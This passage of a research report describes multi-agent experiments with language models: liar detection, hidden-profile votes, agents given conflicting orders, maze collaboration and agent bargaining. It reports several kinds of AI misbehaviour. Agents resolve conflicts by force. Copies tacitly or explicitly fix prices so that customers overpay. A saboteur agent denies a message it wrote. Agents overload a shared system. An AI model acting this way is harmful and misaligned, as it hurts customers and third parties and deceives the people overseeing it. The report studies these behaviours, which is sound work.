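Another experiment tested whether a model notices that one of its sources is lying. The model had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the model. The reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one. In the routing task, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly around 85% of the time even when the scout lied often, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better.

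This helps protect an agent that buys from strangers, as GPT-5.1 did when it trusted its suppliers too much, but it requires little insight into minds. The scouts followed a script and had no motives to work out, so a listener could succeed by counting contradictions and ignoring whichever scout caused the most.

Hidden-profile tasks create the opposite difficulty, because the group has to take into account information that only one member has. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates, Ann and Ben. All four know the same three points in Ann's favour, and each also knows one point in Ben's favour that no one else knows. Each agent therefore knows three points for Ann and one for Ben, but together they know three for Ann and four for Ben. If the points are equally important, they should choose Ben.

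Anthropic ran 400 discussions per model, each among four copies of the model. The better option got at least three of the four votes in about 85% of Mythos 5 groups, compared with 17% to 36% of the other models' groups. Random voting would have produced that result in 31% of groups, so most models did about as well as chance or worse. The task was easy for a single agent with all the facts, which was right nearly every time. The groups did poorly because the facts given to all four agents favored the worse option.

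To succeed, an agent has to realise that the others don't know a fact it holds and that this fact could change the decision. The others then have to take the fact seriously even though everyone already agrees. The scores don't show which of these steps the weaker groups failed at. Groups of people often fail at both, but Anthropic did not test people on these tasks.

More suspicion helps a model against the liar but hurts it in the discussion, so a model can't do well on both tests just by being more trusting or more suspicious. Mythos 5 did well on both, so it was probably better at judging when to trust.

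Kozobarich describes how fragile this judgement was in a Village game in which some agents were secret saboteurs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was a saboteur, and Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out. Sonnet denied having written the message. Although Claude Opus 4.6 produced timestamped records, some of the other agents couldn't find the message, and Opus 4.5 apologised for spreading unverified information.

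### Conflicting orders

Anthropic also gave three copies of a model incompatible orders. Each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time. A run could end in a truce, a settlement by force, withdrawal by all but one agent, or no settlement.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

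Anthropic suspects that success depends partly on whether a model considers how the other agents see the situation and predicts how they will react. All the models first assumed that the other agents were getting in their way on purpose. In many of the successful runs, the agents came to see that the others had different orders. Correcting a wrong belief about another agent's intentions is theory of mind in the ordinary sense.

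The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately. Newer models may also settle more often because their training made them less willing to fight. Anthropic names a second factor, the judgement to stop and ask a human when instructions conflict. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking each agent during the conflict what it thinks the others want. If models that answer correctly still resolved the conflict by force, the problem would be their disposition.

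Anthropic also remarks that cooperation does not rise with capability. Some of the evidence is missing from the 98% figure, which counts only how runs ended. In some Mythos runs, one agent first won by force, and the agents then reversed this and agreed on a truce. The shared game also supports the remark, since Sonnet 5 coordinated better than Mythos Preview. In the hidden-profile task, however, more capable models did better, so the remark holds for only some kinds of cooperation.

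### Identical choices

Copies of a model tend to make the same choice when they are in the same situation. When 30 agents started work on an early version of the game at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score.

The habit does the most damage when agents share a scarce resource. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. Each judged it sensible to keep sending requests, up to 30 a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. An agent that had considered what the others would do could have guessed from its own plan that they would also send repeated requests.

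Identical thinking can also help a group, as it may have helped the teams of copies in Blood on the Clocktower, but sometimes at the expense of others. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, which cost each of them 10 to buy. In theory, sellers in this position undercut each other until the price is close to 10. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

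Models in Vending-Bench Arena also fixed prices, but they had to persuade rivals from other companies. Copies that match a public price may not be reasoning about each other, because each could independently arrive at the simple rule "charge what the others charge." Customers pay too much whether or not the copies reason about each other, and a regulator would find no messages to prove that they coordinated.

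### Models that succeed alone and fail in pairs

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's performance drops when it works with another agent. They tested 32 models on six-by-six grid mazes. Two agents each got a copy of the maze with about half the squares hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move and could talk however they liked. For comparison, a single agent solved the same mazes with both copies.

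Pairs scored 1 for reaching the goal and less if they stopped short. If the shortest path is eight steps and a pair ends up two steps away, it scores (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. Nearly every model scored lower when paired with a copy of itself than alone, and the smaller versions of a model often had the largest drops.

Two agents can exchange messages and still misunderstand each other. In one failure, the first Grok 3 agent described squares by row and then column without saying so, and the second read the numbers as column and then row. The start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same squares in both systems, so nothing looked wrong. The first agent had called square (1,2) open, but the second saw a wall at what it took to be (1,2). The first then gave up a correct reading of its own map.

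OpenAI's o3 usually avoided this by starting with a full description of its map, the order of its coordinates and a list of the squares it needed to know about. GPT-4.1 mini, which could also solve mazes alone, only suggested sharing what was near the start. Pairs of o3 scored 0.88, compared with 0.39 for pairs of GPT-4.1 mini. Across many conversations, pairs that established such basics did better, even after Davidson and colleagues allowed for the model family and the length of the path.

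The study also paired models from different developers, which Anthropic's experiments did not. Each row gives the model that spoke first:

| First speaker | With Grok 3 mini | With Gemini 2.5 Flash | With Claude Sonnet 4 | With GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
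| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The margins of error are mostly between 0.05 and 0.09, so small differences mean little. But in all six mixed pairs, the score was higher when the model that did better with its own copy spoke first. Claude Sonnet 4 did badly with its own copy but well when Gemini or Grok spoke first, so it could follow a good system even though it rarely set one up.

Grok 3 mini also corrected its partners. When Gemini claimed that a square was a wall, Grok pointed out that the map Gemini had shared earlier showed it as open. Gemini checked and agreed. To make this correction, Grok had to track what Gemini could see as well as what it claimed.

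o3 helped a weaker partner more by starting the conversation than by joining it later. When o3 wrote only the opening message and a weaker model then took over, the pair did much better than two weak models, although o3 had seen only half of the maze. Joining later probably helped less because o3 tended to copy the style of the existing conversation. In one mixed pair, for example, GPT-4.1 mini opened by suggesting a move, and o3 went along without describing its whole map.

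These models date from 2025, and newer ones may have closed much of the gap. Agents would also solve much of the problem, without thinking about their partner, if they always explained their coordinates. People often solve it in a similar way, by agreeing on standard forms and units.

Pairs of copies were less likely to have a conflict than mixed pairs. Their odds were 0.6 times as high, so if half of the mixed pairs had a conflict, about 37% of the pairs of copies would. Fewer conflicts don't necessarily mean better work, since an agent that agrees too easily also accepts its partner's mistakes.

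### Bargaining for an owner

Agents that work together may also represent people who want different things. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and the agents then bargained without human help. Anthropic ran the market four times, twice using only Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two runs, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

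The stronger agents got better results for their owners, closing about two more deals per person. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken bicycle when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

The owners barely noticed a difference between the models. They rated deals by either one as almost exactly fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is the middle. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Without knowing which was which, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred Haiku's. Chance could easily produce that split, though the group is too small to rule out a slight preference. But these people could compare the results of all four runs, while an owner in a real market would see only one.

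Opus may have gained its advantage without understanding the other side any better. It offered a lab-grown ruby for $60, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. Haiku asked for $40 and accepted $35. A higher opening price explains much of that gap, and an agent can set one without knowing anything about the buyer. The experiment also doesn't show how a Claude agent would do against a GPT agent, because both models were Claudes.

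Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to prices or sales, so an owner with a weaker agent could not easily make up for it with instructions. Understanding the owner was a separate problem from bargaining. One agent judged its owner's taste well but bought him the same model of snowboard he already had.
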